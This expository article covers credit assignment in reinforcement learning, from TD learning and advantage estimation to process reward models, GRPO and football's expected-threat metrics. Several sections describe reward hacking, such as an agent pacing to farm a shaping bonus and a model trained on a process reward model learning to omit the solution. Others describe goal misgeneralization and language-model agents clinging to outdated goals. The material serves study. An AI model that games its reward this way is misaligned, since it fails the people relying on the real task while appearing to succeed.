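# Crediting intermediate actions toward distant goals, and the reward hacking it invites

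## Why distant goals make credit hard to assign

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward in future. Researchers have used the method to train programs that play board and video games, robots that walk and, since the early 2020s, language models that answer questions and write software.

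In many of these tasks, the outcome is decided at the end. A chess player wins or loses on the last move, and a programmer learns whether a repair works when the tests run. By then the agent has taken dozens or thousands of actions, some useless or harmful, and must work out which ones to repeat. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) quotes the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, who described it as "how to distribute the credit of success among the multitude of decisions involved". *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) defines it as learning an action's influence on an outcome from a finite amount of experience. The limit matters because, with unlimited experience, plain averaging would settle most questions of credit.

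A common remedy is to give credit for intermediate steps. This often speeds up learning, but it also gives the agent a way to earn reward without reaching the goal.

### A corridor with its exit five steps away

In a simple example, an agent starts at the closed end of a corridor of six cells. The exit is the sixth cell, five steps away. Each cell is a state, the situation the agent is in at a given moment. In every state the agent has two possible actions, a step towards the exit and a step back. At the closed end, a step back leaves it where it was. Reaching the exit earns a reward of 1, and every other step earns 0. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose its actions. A small table of probabilities would be enough for the corridor, but in modern systems the policy is usually a neural network. A rollout is one complete run of a policy, from a starting point to the end.

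The agent tries to maximise its return, which is the sum of rewards from a given moment on. Later rewards usually count for less: a discount factor, written γ and lying between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. If r₁ is the reward for the action the agent is about to take, r₂ the reward for the one after it, and so on, then

return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + …

With γ = 0.9, an agent that walks straight out has a return of 0.9⁴, about 0.66, from the starting cell. From the next three cells, the return is 0.73, 0.81 and 0.9, and from the cell beside the exit it is 1. Discounting gives a quick exit a higher return than a slow one, and it keeps the return finite in tasks that never end.

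Suppose the agent, still choosing at random, takes two steps forward, one back and four forward, and so gets out on its seventh step. It receives a single reward, at the end. If we credit each step with the return that followed it, the first step gets 0.53, the second 0.59 and the third 0.66. The third step was the only mistake in the run, yet it gets more credit than the two correct steps before it because it came later.

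The useful comparison is between different actions in the same state. Three steps from the exit, walking straight out is worth 0.81, while stepping back and then walking straight out is worth 0.66. An agent that tosses a coin to choose its first step, then walks straight out, can expect about 0.73. An action's advantage is its value minus the average value of the policy's actions in that state, so stepping forward has an advantage of about +0.08 and stepping back about −0.08.

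Zhang (2026) generalizes this comparison in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of 69 papers on credit assignment for language models. The method is to restore the exact situation before an action, continue from it once with that action and once with a substitute, and average the difference in outcome over many repeats. This is easy in a corridor, but a live website or a football match cannot be restored to an earlier state.

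### How far away the goals are

Assigning credit is easy over five steps but much harder over a game of Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five players try to destroy each other's base. A game lasts about 45 minutes at 30 frames per second, and OpenAI Five, the agent that beat the world champions in 2019, chose an action every fourth frame. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) gives the total as approximately 20,000 steps per game, compared with about 80 moves in chess and 150 in Go.

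With a discount factor (γ) of 0.9, a win 20,000 steps away would be worth effectively nothing on the first move. OpenAI (2018) described raising γ from 0.998 to 0.9997 during training, which lengthened the delay at which a reward loses half its value from 46 seconds to five minutes. Even at 0.9997, the same win would be worth about one four-hundredth of its full value on the first move.

Language models have reached similar lengths. A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each token is a choice. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the technical report on a Chinese open-weight model, compares five models on olympiad-style mathematics problems and gives output lengths of 18,000 to 45,000 tokens per problem. Single attempts can run much longer. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) records a failed attempt by DeepSeek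 V4 Pro that took 94,254 tokens, compared with 18,599 for a successful attempt at another problem. The failed attempt gets a single verdict, "wrong", for all of its tokens.

When a language model works as an agent, calling tools and reading the results, the natural unit for assigning credit is the turn, meaning one action together with the environment's response. Zhang gives a typical range of 10 to more than 100 turns per task, and cites one set-up on SWE-bench, a benchmark of repairs to real software projects, in which agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. That is about 2,000 tokens a turn, so the question of credit arises for each turn and again for the tokens inside it. On the same benchmark, *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) reports medians of about 40 turns for a small model and 70 to 74 for a large one. The large model's median rose to 108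 when the experimenters removed its planning step. In *SWE-INTERACT* (2026), where a simulated user keeps sending corrections to a coding agent, one of the longest sessions ran to over 1,000 steps.

### Why an outcome reward alone teaches slowly

An outcome reward depends only on the final result, such as a win or a correct answer. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used method for training language models, illustrates learning from outcome rewards alone. The model attempts the same problem several times, say 16, and a checker marks each attempt 1 or 0. In the simple version that *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) uses, the method subtracts the group's average from each mark to get that attempt's advantage. If four attempts succeed, the average is 0.25, so each success gets an advantage of +0.75 and each failure gets −0.25.

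GRPO applies that one number to every token of the attempt, so training makes every token of a successful attempt more likely, including any blunder the model later corrected. It also makes every token of a failed attempt less likely, including the sound ones. Zhang points out that in an agent's task, a single wrong tool call at turn 3 causes dozens of correct actions after it to receive the same penalty.

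A pass-or-fail verdict also provides little information. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* gives the example of a model that answers "21" to an arithmetic question and learns that 21 is wrong, but not whether it confused the order of operations or made an arithmetic error. The verdict carries at most one bit, however long the attempt, and reaches that maximum only when success and failure are equally likely. For a model that succeeds once in 100 attempts, the average is about 0.08 bits. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) attributes this problem to reducing each attempt to one number, not to reinforcement learning itself.

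Averaging over many runs separates good actions from bad ones, since harmful actions turn up more often in failures, but it is slow. If an action raises the chance of winning from 50 to 51 per cent, an experimenter needs about 20,000 runs with the action and 20,000 without it to distinguish that difference from luck at two standard errors. Most single actions in a game of 20,000 steps probably change the chance of winning by less than one percentage point.

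Sometimes no run succeeds, so there are no successes to average. If every run in the corridor ends after five steps, an agent that moves at random gets out once in 32 runs. If the corridor is 20 steps long and the limit is 20, it gets out about once in a million. The problem is sharper in GRPO, because when all 16 attempts fail, the average is 0, every advantage is 0, and the reward contributes nothing to the update. The same happens when all 16 succeed, but then there is less left to learn. A model with a 1 per cent chance of solving a problem will fail all 16 attempts about 85 per cent of the time. *Max Out GRPO Signal* calls the set of such problems the "dead zone". On the paper's hard problems, a model trained with ordinary GRPO could solve only about 35 per cent, even with 16 tries at each. *VeriGate* (2026) notes that the part of the update that holds the model close to a reference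 version keeps running when the reward part vanishes, and that the policy can then drift or unlearn what it knew.

Outcome rewards can still work. A language model has already trained on text, so it starts with some chance of success on many problems. According to Zhang, models such as DeepSeek-R1 learned to write long chains of reasoning from rewards given only for correct final answers. OpenAI also tried training a one-against-one Dota bot with rewards based only on whether it won or lost. The bot trained about ten times more slowly than usual and stalled for a while, but it reached the level of semi-professional players. The case for intermediate credit is that it can speed up training and help an agent solve problems it would otherwise never solve.

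### Four sources of credit along the way

An intermediate reward arrives before the final result, for a step or event that somebody thinks will help. Reward shaping adds such rewards to an outcome reward to speed up learning. A step can also get credit from a prediction, without any new reward. In practice, credit for intermediate steps comes from four sources.

A learned value estimate predicts the return that will follow from a state. It usually comes from a neural network trained on earlier runs. In the corridor, a good estimate rises from 0.66 to 1 on the way to the exit, so a step forward earns credit as soon as the prediction goes up.

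A hand-written bonus is simpler. Designers pick events they believe lead to success and assign a reward value to each, as OpenAI did for kills and gathered resources in Dota 2.

Nobody can list the useful events in written reasoning in advance, so developers train a process reward model (PRM) to score each step of the reasoning or of a task. Cheng and colleagues describe two ways to get its training data. People can mark individual steps right or wrong, or a computer can finish the solution many times from a given step and count how often the answer is correct. Both take much more labor or computation than checking a final answer.

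The remaining source is an overseer's judgement. A person, or a model that the developers trust, credits an action for how promising it seems, without waiting for its results.

Denser credit can save a lot of computation. Thinking Machines compares reinforcement learning on outcomes to playing chess without a coach. It recommends having a stronger language model grade each token that a weaker one writes, as a chess teacher might grade every move from "blunder" to "brilliant". It cites results from the Qwen team, who raised a small model's score on a mathematics contest from 55.0 to 67.6 per cent with 17,920 GPU hours of reinforcement learning, or to 74.4 per cent with 1,800 GPU hours of token-by-token grading. The comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of dense credit, because it assumes a teacher that can already do the task.

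All four sources are stand-ins for the goal. Zhang would treat value networks, process reward models (PRMs) and judges as proxies until someone has calibrated them against the results of continuing the run or changing the action.

### Reward hacking, and two kinds of error

Reward hacking means raising the measured reward in a way that does not serve the goal it stands for. It can happen even in the corridor. Suppose a designer adds a bonus of 0.5 for every step towards the exit and forgets to deduct anything for a step back. With γ = 0.9, walking straight out now yields a return of about 2.70. Walking to the cell beside the exit and then pacing back and forth forever yields about 3.27, so a well-trained agent will pace instead of leaving.

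A bonus of 0.1 would have been safe at that discount factor, but not at γ = 0.99, which a longer task would require. From the cell beside the exit, pacing would then be worth about 5.0 and leaving 1.1, because a small repeatable bonus is worth more to an agent that gives the distant future more weight.

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) asked whether a careful designer could rule out reward hacking. They call a proxy "unhackable" if raising its expected return can never lower the expected return under the true reward. They proved that if the agent may adopt any policy, including randomized ones, two reward functions that rank policies differently can meet this standard only when one of them is constant. An agent can learn nothing from a constant reward, so for practically any useful proxy that is not equivalent to the goal, some change of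 policy raises the expected proxy return and lowers the expected true return. Whether training will find that change is an empirical question.

A faulty reward needs a different fix from a faulty value estimate. In a reward error, the rewards diverge from the goal. The pacing agent already predicts its rewards accurately, so more training or a better value estimate will only make it pace more reliably. The fix is to change the reward or, where the agent exploits a bug, the environment. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) classifies cases of reward hacking by which of these two changes they need, but notes that the boundary is fuzzy because scoring rules and environment together define a task.

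A value error is a wrong prediction of a correct reward. Suppose the corridor has a side door that opens into a closet, and a value network early in training rates the closet at 0.95. The agent goes in and gets no reward, so the next update lowers the estimate. The agent wastes some runs before further updates correct the error. An estimate that is too low can last longer, because the agent may never visit the state and get the reward that would correct it.

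This self-correction works only while real outcomes keep updating the estimate. If a developer freezes a prediction and uses it as the reward, any error in the prediction becomes an error in the reward, and the agent's later experience won't correct it. This often happens with process reward models. Cheng and colleagues trained one on steps that people had marked, then rewarded a language model with the sum of its scores over the steps, as is usual. The language model learned to write the preliminary thinking, which scored well, and leave out the solution.

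## How agents learn the value of intermediate states, and how it steers them

An agent can learn a value estimate, its prediction of the return from a state, by waiting for each run to end and averaging the returns. It can also adjust the estimate after every step to bring it closer to the one for the next state. The choice of method affects how fast credit reaches early actions and how much a mistaken estimate can misdirect the agent.

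### Averaging returns, or learning from the next estimate

Monte Carlo estimation is the averaging method. When a run ends, the agent goes back over the states it passed through and moves each estimate part of the way towards the return that followed:

V(s) ← V(s) + α × (return − V(s))

Here V(s) is the estimate for state s, and α is the learning rate, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how far each update moves the estimate. The update doesn't use the estimates of other states, so an error in one can't spread to another. But the return includes the effects of every later action and chance event, and these may take many runs to average out.

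Temporal-difference learning updates after every step. In place of the full return, it uses the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the next state. The gap between that figure and the old estimate is the temporal-difference error, written δ:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

where r is the reward for the step and s′ is the state it led to. The agent then changes V(s) by α × δ. A positive δ means that the step went better than predicted.

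Suppose an agent always moves through three states, from A to B to C, and then exits. The step out of C earns a reward of 1 and the other steps earn 0, so with γ = 0.9 the correct values are 0.81 for A, 0.9 for B and 1 for C. All three estimates start at 0, and α is 0.5.

On the first run, the steps out of A and B give errors of 0, since neither earns a reward and the next state's estimate is 0. The step out of C gives δ = 1 + 0 − 0 = 1, which raises V(C) to 0.5. On the second run, the step out of B gives δ = 0 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.45, so V(B) rises to 0.225, and V(C) rises to 0.75. A's estimate first changes on the third run, when its error is 0.9 × 0.225 − 0, about 0.20, and V(A) rises to 0.10.

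| After run | V(A) | V(B) | V(C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.23 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.62 | 0.94 |
| 10 | 0.77 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Correct value | 0.81 | 0.90 | 1.00 |

Credit moves back one state per run. Monte Carlo estimation would have raised all three estimates after one run, to 0.41, 0.45 and 0.50.

Temporal-difference learning does better than Monte Carlo estimation when luck matters. Suppose the step out of C succeeds only half the time, and the agent has already passed through C hundreds of times, so V(C) is close to 0.5. The agent then discovers a new state that leads to C, but the run fails. To value the new state, Monte Carlo estimation uses only that run's return of 0. Temporal-difference learning uses 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, which is correct because it draws on all the earlier visits to C. It can also learn during a long game, before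 the game ends.

A table of estimates is enough for three states. In larger tasks, developers train a neural network, called the critic, to compute the estimate from what the agent observes. Adjusting the critic for one state also changes its output for similar states, so credit no longer has to move back one step at a time, but errors spread in the same way. For a language model, the state is the prompt plus the tokens written so far. Zhang notes that the quality of critics for language models is still in dispute.

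### From value estimates to credit for actions

The temporal-difference error δ also measures how good an action was. If the critic is exactly right, the average of r + γV(s′) over everything that might happen next is the action's value, and subtracting V(s) gives the action's advantage. A single δ is then a noisy estimate of that advantage. The noise averages out over many samples, but an inaccurate critic makes the average itself wrong.

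To rely less on the critic, the agent can wait longer before consulting it. Number the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, with δ₀ the error for the step out of s₀. Then

looking one step ahead: δ₀ = r₁ + γV(s₁) − V(s₀)

looking two steps ahead: δ₀ + γδ₁ = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²V(s₂) − V(s₀)

The estimate V(s₁) cancels in the second line because δ₀ contains +γV(s₁) and γδ₁ contains −γV(s₁). Each further step replaces another prediction with a real reward and discounts the remaining prediction more heavily. The sum over the whole run is the full return minus V(s₀).

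Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, combined all these versions in a weighted average. The one-step version gets weight (1 − λ), the two-step version (1 − λ)λ, the three-step version (1 − λ)λ², and so on, where λ is a number between 0 and 1. Since δ₀ appears in every version, its weights add up to 1. The next error, δ₁, appears in all but the one-step version, always multiplied by γ, so its total weight is γλ. The whole average reduces to

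advantage estimate = δ₀ + γλδ₁ + (γλ)²δ₂ + (γλ)³δ₃ + …

With λ = 0, the estimate is just δ₀, which relies on the critic to predict all reward after the first step. With λ = 1, the estimate is the Monte Carlo return minus V(s₀), so the critic serves only as a baseline.

Values of λ between 0 and 1 trade bias, an error that more data doesn't remove, against variance, the scatter from one run to the next. Suppose an action leads to a state from which half of all runs win, but the critic estimates the chance at 0.7. Ignoring discounting, λ = 0 gives the action 0.2 too much credit on every run, and more runs don't reduce that error if the critic's estimate stays the same. With λ = 1, the agent uses the actual result, 0 or 1, which is off by 0.5 on each run but correct on average. After 100 runs, the average is typically within about 0.05 of the true value.

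Schulman and colleagues consider bias more harmful than variance, because it can make training settle on a poor policy even with unlimited data. In their experiments with simulated walking robots, the best λ was much lower than the best γ. They think this is because a γ below 1 distorts the estimate of total reward even when the critic is perfect, while a λ below 1 does so only when the critic is wrong.

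With common settings, credit assignment still depends heavily on the critic. When γ = 0.999 and λ = 0.95, as in the coin and key experiments below, an error 20 steps ahead is weighted by about 35 per cent, and one 100 steps ahead by about half of one per cent. A result that far away influences an action almost entirely through the critic's estimates for the states in between. GRPO avoids this dependence by having no critic, but it assigns credit uniformly across actions.

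### How the estimate steers behaviour

An agent with a critic usually has a separate network for its policy, called the actor. In Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a widely used method for training such agents, each update makes actions with positive advantage estimates more likely and those with negative estimates less likely, while limiting how much the policy changes. An action can therefore become more likely long before any reward arrives, because it led to a state with a high value estimate from the critic.

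Staying in such a state earns no further credit. If the critic's estimate for a state is 0.9, the discount factor is 0.9, and the agent waits there for a step without reward, the error is 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.9 = −0.09. Because the error subtracts V(s), the agent gets credit for an improvement only once, on arrival. Using a value estimate as a potential relies on the same subtraction, and leaving it out changes what the agent learns to do.

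Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, analysed the mistake of confusing a state's value with its reward, using an environment with three states. The agent spends most of its time in a common state with no reward. From there it occasionally reaches a means state, which has a reward of −1 per step and is useful only because it leads to a goal state with a large reward. After the goal, the agent returns to the common state. Suppose the goal's reward is 20 and each attempt to leave the common state succeeds one time in 100. A full cycle then takes 102 steps on average and earns 19, or 0.19 per step. If a designer changes the means state's reward from −1 to +1 because it leads to the goal, staying there forever earns 1 per step, while completing the cycle earns only 0.21. The agent stays, and its true reward is −1 per step, the worst possible result.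 Marklund and colleagues proved that any fixed degree of confusion between value and reward, however slight, has this effect once the goal is rewarding enough and hard enough to revisit.

The confusion can come from people's judgements as well as from hand-written bonuses. A person choosing between two short clips of behaviour may favour the one that ends in a promising position. If the training method assumes that people judge only the rewards inside the clip, the learned reward function will give reward for reaching promising positions. Marklund and colleagues proved that when each clip shows a single step, the learned reward equals the value function plus a constant.

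The discount factor, γ, determines how far ahead rewards count. Schulman and colleagues describe discounting as dropping effects much more than 1/(1 − γ) steps away, which is 10 steps for γ = 0.9, 1,000 for γ = 0.999 and about 3,300 for the 0.9997 that OpenAI Five reached. Changing γ can change which path an agent chooses. If one path gives a reward of 1 after 10 steps and another gives 3 after 100, an agent with γ = 0.99 takes the longer path, because it is worth 1.10 and the shorter one 0.90. With γ = 0.9, the agent takes the shorter path, which is worth 0.35, because the longer one is worth less than 0.001.

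In Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft, the agent earns a reward of 1 the first time it completes each of 22 achievements, such as making a tool or mining a diamond. It also gains 0.1 for each health point it recovers and loses 0.1 for each one it loses. Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026), in *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, trained a PPO agent on the game and recorded 10,000 episodes. The critic's value estimate started high and fell towards zero as the agent ran out of achievements to complete. In 69.0 per cent of episodes, the agent then walked into lava, which ended the game without a penalty.

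Discounting helps explain why the agent entered the lava. With γ = 0.99, losing a health point now and recovering it 50 steps later yields −0.1 + 0.06, or about −0.04, so an agent with nothing left to achieve does better by ending the game. The critic's estimate was negative just before the agent entered the lava in 71.84 per cent of cases. A penalty of 2 for dying stopped the behaviour and raised success on the two hardest achievements. This improvement suggests the agent had been giving up rewards it could have earned, as does the fact that 64.2 per cent of the episodes without a diamond also ended in lava.

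### How errors spread, and when outcomes correct them

An overestimate spreads back to earlier states in the same way as a real reward. In the earlier chain of three states, suppose C is now a dead end worth nothing, but the agent wrongly estimates its value at 1. A and B start at 0, and the learning rate and discount factor are unchanged.

| After run | V(A) | V(B) | V(C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
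| 1 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.06 |

By the fourth run, the estimate for C is nearly right, but the estimate for A, two steps earlier, is at its most inaccurate. The step from B to C had an error of +0.9 on the first run, and the step from A to B had an error of +0.41 on the second. An agent that could choose its steps would therefore have learned to head for the dead end before it learned to avoid it.

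Overestimates are more likely to matter when a policy seeks out high estimates. Given ten equally good doors, the agent will tend to pick the one whose value its critic overestimates most. While training continues, results worse than predicted lower the estimate, as they did with the closet in the corridor.

After training ends, rewards may repeatedly fall short of an agent's estimates without changing its networks. Outcomes also can't correct an estimate that depends on the wrong feature if that feature predicts reward perfectly throughout training, because the temporal-difference errors then average zero.

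*Breaking Habits* (2025) illustrates this with a corridor that has a key at one end and a door at the other. The agent earns 1 for reaching the door with the key and 0 for reaching it without. It can observe its location and whether it has the key. In training it always starts near the key, collects it and walks to the door, so it always has the key when it nears the door, and location alone predicts the reward. If the trained agent is instead started near the door, it goes straight there without the key. The critic's predictions were accurate for every state the trained agent visited from its usual start.

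### Keys, chests and coins

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations in deep reinforcement learning of what they call goal misgeneralization. An agent in a new environment keeps its skills but pursues something other than the goal its training rewarded. This differs from reward hacking because the reward function was correct and the agent's score on it fell.

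In the keys-and-chests experiment, the agent moved through a maze, picking up keys and opening chests. Opening a chest used up one key and was the only action that earned a reward. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so keys were scarce and the agent could use nearly every key it found to open a chest. The test mazes had twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were useless.

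The agent regularly went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, which gained it nothing and delayed the remaining reward. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys pictured in the inventory display in the corner of the screen. Langosco and colleagues suggest that key collecting was easier to learn than chest opening because it happened more often and usually led to reward. They did not examine the critic in this experiment, so the behaviour is consistent with the critic overvaluing keys but doesn't establish that it did.

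They did examine it in CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent runs and jumps past obstacles to a coin worth 10. During training on 100,000 generated levels, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end.

Raw success rates can hide this failure, because an agent running to the right often hits the coin by accident. In *CoinRun* (2023), a replication, the trained agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of levels, and a baseline agent got it in 55.50 per cent. The small difference may reflect only skill at avoiding monsters and lava. Another agent in the replication kept learning in the new levels without any reward information, and it turned back for a coin where the standard agent got stuck.

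Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's value estimates on 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a visible coin. The coin made no discernible difference, but the estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, so the critic had learned to value the place where the coin used to be.

The actor had learned something different from the critic. The researchers made the end wall permeable and let the agent run. The critic's estimate peaked just in front of the wall, so an agent that followed its critic should have stopped there or come back. But in all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept going right.

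An agent may therefore not pursue what its critic rates highly. The critic influences the actor only during training, by grading the actions the actor tries. Once trained, the agent acts on its policy without using the critic. In the training levels, moving right and approaching the wall were the same thing, so the grades could not distinguish them, and the actor and critic learned different simple rules. Inspecting a value network can therefore reveal a mistake in what training rewarded, but it doesn't reliably predict what the agent will do somewhere new. The evidence for this mismatch comes from one game and one network design, in which the actor and critic shared most of their layers.

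Varying the training levels largely fixed the problem. Putting the coin in a random place in 2 per cent of levels greatly improved the agent's performance. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and found that spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of each level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. With either change, reaching the end and getting the coin have different results in some runs, which gives the critic an error to learn from.

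### Later tests of means that no longer serve their end

Psychologists have a standard test for whether an animal or person acts for the sake of a result. They train an action that produces some outcome, make the outcome worthless, and see whether the action stops. If it continues, they call it a habit. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (2026) proposes using this test, called outcome devaluation, on trained AI agents, either by setting the reward to zero or by telling the agent that the outcome no longer matters. It warns that agents can solve such simple tasks in many ways, so behaviour alone is weak evidence of the cause. Several recent experiments resemble this test, although their designs differ.

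Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, rebuilt keys-and-chests with 3 keys and 10 chests in most training levels and 10 keys and 3 chests in the test, and varied the share of training levels that resembled the test. With ordinary training, agents kept collecting more keys than they needed until that share reached about 10 per cent, five times the share that had been enough in CoinRun. In a maze where a mouse must find cheese that usually lies on a dish, about 1 per cent was enough.

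The theory behind the experiment explains why a few counterexamples may not help. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and only 1 per cent of levels distinguish the real goal from its stand-in. Ignoring the real goal then lowers the average return by at most 0.01, so training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible average return can leave the wrong behaviour in place.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose training more often on levels with high regret, where the agent's return falls furthest short of the best possible return. If an agent collects useless keys, levels full of useless keys produce high regret and come up more often. The strongest version, which calculated the best possible return exactly, worked in every environment even when only 0.001 per cent of the original levels were informative, but real tasks seldom allow that calculation. In the keys-and-chests environment, the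 method did worse than ordinary training when it estimated the best return from the agent's own past scores, because the agent had seldom scored well in levels with few chests and its regret there was easy to underestimate.

A learned goal can also outlast the training that rewarded it. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach coloured shapes in mazes, most of them in two stages with different targets. They then gave each agent pairs of objects and recorded which it reached first. After the second stage, agents still tended to pursue features of the first target, even when the second target did not share them. The second-stage mazes in these runs contained only the new target, so pursuing the old one never reduced an agent's reward. Because the first target had been an end in itself, the experiment tests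 whether a learned goal persists, and does not strictly test how agents come to value a means to an end.

It is still hard to predict which features an agent will come to value. Brown and Young found that shape mattered more than colour. Langosco and colleagues had earlier found the reverse: in a maze experiment, an agent trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89 per cent of the time.

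Critics can learn when a means to a goal is useful, given suitable experience. Naderi and colleagues edited saved Crafter states to add or remove a diamond and the iron pickaxe needed to mine it. In 95.61 per cent of the states, the critic gave its highest estimate to the version with both. Adding late-game tools and materials to the agent's inventory usually lowered the estimate, because each achievement is rewarded only once and a full inventory suggests that most of the reward has already been collected. Crafter generates a new map for every episode, so the agent encounters diamonds both with and without the pickaxe and, unlike the CoinRun agents, can learn from the difference in results.

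Language-model agents receive their goals mostly through instructions, so they can keep pursuing a means they no longer need even without a critic. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, tested OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B in text-based mazes. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 runs. With the door removed, it still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its wasted moves went towards the key. When two routes were equally short and one had a useless key on it, the model collected the key in 67.3 per cent of runs.

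Some of those pickups may have been accidental, since the model collected a key by walking over it, but accident less easily explains why it preferred the route with the key. The researchers suspect that the model had learned from text about games to associate keys with progress. The habit did little harm, as the model still reached the goal in 98.9 per cent of runs with the door gone.

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, came closer to outcome devaluation by telling agents in advance when an instrumental goal would end. In a simulated stock market, language models from 2024 and 2025 had to pursue the instrumental goal of minimising emissions for 16 or 32 steps, then switch to maximising profit once they passed a stated threshold. Most of the models recognised the switch, and most of the newer ones then followed the new goal closely, though Qwen3-235B and Claude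 Sonnet 4.5 followed it less closely.

The failures became more common when the models took over from GPT-4o-mini, a weaker model that had kept pursuing the old goal for ten steps after the switch. After the 32-step version, only GPT-5.1 consistently recovered within ten steps. The others typically put new money into profitable stocks but failed to sell the low-emission stocks they already held, although their instructions required them to use the whole budget for the current goal.

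## How sports analysts credit actions that do not score

Football analysts also have to credit steps towards a rare and distant result. A match contains about 1,600 actions on the ball, according to *VAEP*, a web page by KU Leuven's sports analytics group, and shots make up less than 1 per cent of what most players do. Counting only goals and assists leaves nearly all actions without credit.

Expected goals (xG), the best-known improvement, estimates the chance that a shot goes in. It covers only shots, so some analysts credited a shot's xG to every player involved in the build-up. Get Goalside's *Research in Focus* (2022) names two such metrics, xGChain and xGBuildup. A harmless sideways pass earned the same credit as the pass that split the defence, much as GRPO gives every token of a successful attempt the same advantage.

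Newer methods first put a value on the state of the game, and then credit each action with the change it made:

credit for an action = V(state after) − V(state before)

Davis, Bransen and colleagues (2022) note in *Evaluating Sports Analytics Models* that almost every method that values all types of action, whatever the sport, credits an action with the value of the game state after it minus the value before it. This value, V, is the chance of scoring in some methods and the chance of winning the match in others. Until a goal is scored, the difference is the temporal-difference error with γ = 1.

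### Expected Threat on a pitch with three zones

Expected Threat (xT) is the simplest widely used version. Karun Singh published it in a 2019 blog post, and Soccermatics' *Evaluating actions* traces the mathematical idea to work by Sarah Rudd in 2011. It is a Markov model, which means that the chances of what happens next depend only on the current state and not on how play got there. In xT, the state is simply the zone of the pitch where the ball is. Van Roy, Robberechts and colleagues (2020), in *Valuing On-the-Ball Actions in Soccer*, give the value of a zone z as

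xT(z) = s(z) × xG(z) + m(z) × Σ T(z→z′) × xT(z′)

Here s(z) is the chance that a player with the ball in zone z shoots, and xG(z) is the chance that the shot scores. m(z) is the chance that the player instead moves the ball by passing or dribbling. T(z→z′) is the chance that such a move takes the ball to zone z′, and the sum runs over all zones. Moves that lose the ball end the possession and add nothing.

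Take a pitch with three zones. In zone C, nearest the goal, players always shoot, and they score 20 per cent of the time. In zone B they shoot 20 per cent of the time and score with 5 per cent of those shots. Otherwise they pass, and 40 per cent of the passes reach C. In zone A they only pass, and half the passes reach B. All other passes lose the ball. Then

xT(C) = 1 × 0.20 = 0.20

xT(B) = 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.20 = 0.01 + 0.064 = 0.074

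xT(A) = 1 × 0.5 × 0.074 = 0.037

On a real pitch the ball can go from any zone to any other, so there is no last zone to work back from. Instead, a computer sets every value to 0 and applies the equation repeatedly. In the example, the first round gives C its 0.20 and B the 0.01 from its own shots, while A stays at 0. The second round raises B to 0.074 and A to 0.005, and the third raises A to 0.037. After n rounds, a zone's value is the chance of scoring within the next n actions. Singh looked five actions ahead, and in one zone his post highlights, the team scored within five actions 9.4 per cent of the time. Van Roy and colleagues divided the pitch into 16 by 12 zones and needed six rounds for the values to settle. *What Happened Next?* (2021) used 43 rounds on a grid of the same size.

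A completed pass from A to B earns 0.074 − 0.037 = 0.037, and one from B to C earns 0.20 − 0.074 = 0.126. Together they earn 0.163, the difference between the values of C and A.

If a lost ball counts as a fall to 0, the credits also show which choices are better than usual. A pass from A gains 0.037 half the time and loses 0.037 the other half, so it averages zero, as it must when passing is the only option. Players in B can pass or shoot. A pass averages 0.4 × 0.126 − 0.6 × 0.074, or about +0.006, and a shot averages 0.05 − 0.074 = −0.024. These averages are called the advantages of passing and shooting, and they show that players in B would do better to shoot less.

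Van Roy and colleagues, however, define xT credit only for successful moves. Suppose a player in B tries a more ambitious pass that reaches C 30 per cent of the time. Counting the lost balls, the team loses an average of 0.014 per attempt, but if only successes count, the player's rating rises by an average of 0.038 per attempt.

### Passing to and fro

A pass back from B to A earns 0.037 − 0.074 = −0.037, which cancels the credit for the pass forward. However many times the two players exchange the ball, their total credit is unchanged once it returns to A, because the changes in value around any loop add up to zero. Designers of shaping rewards rely on the same cancellation.

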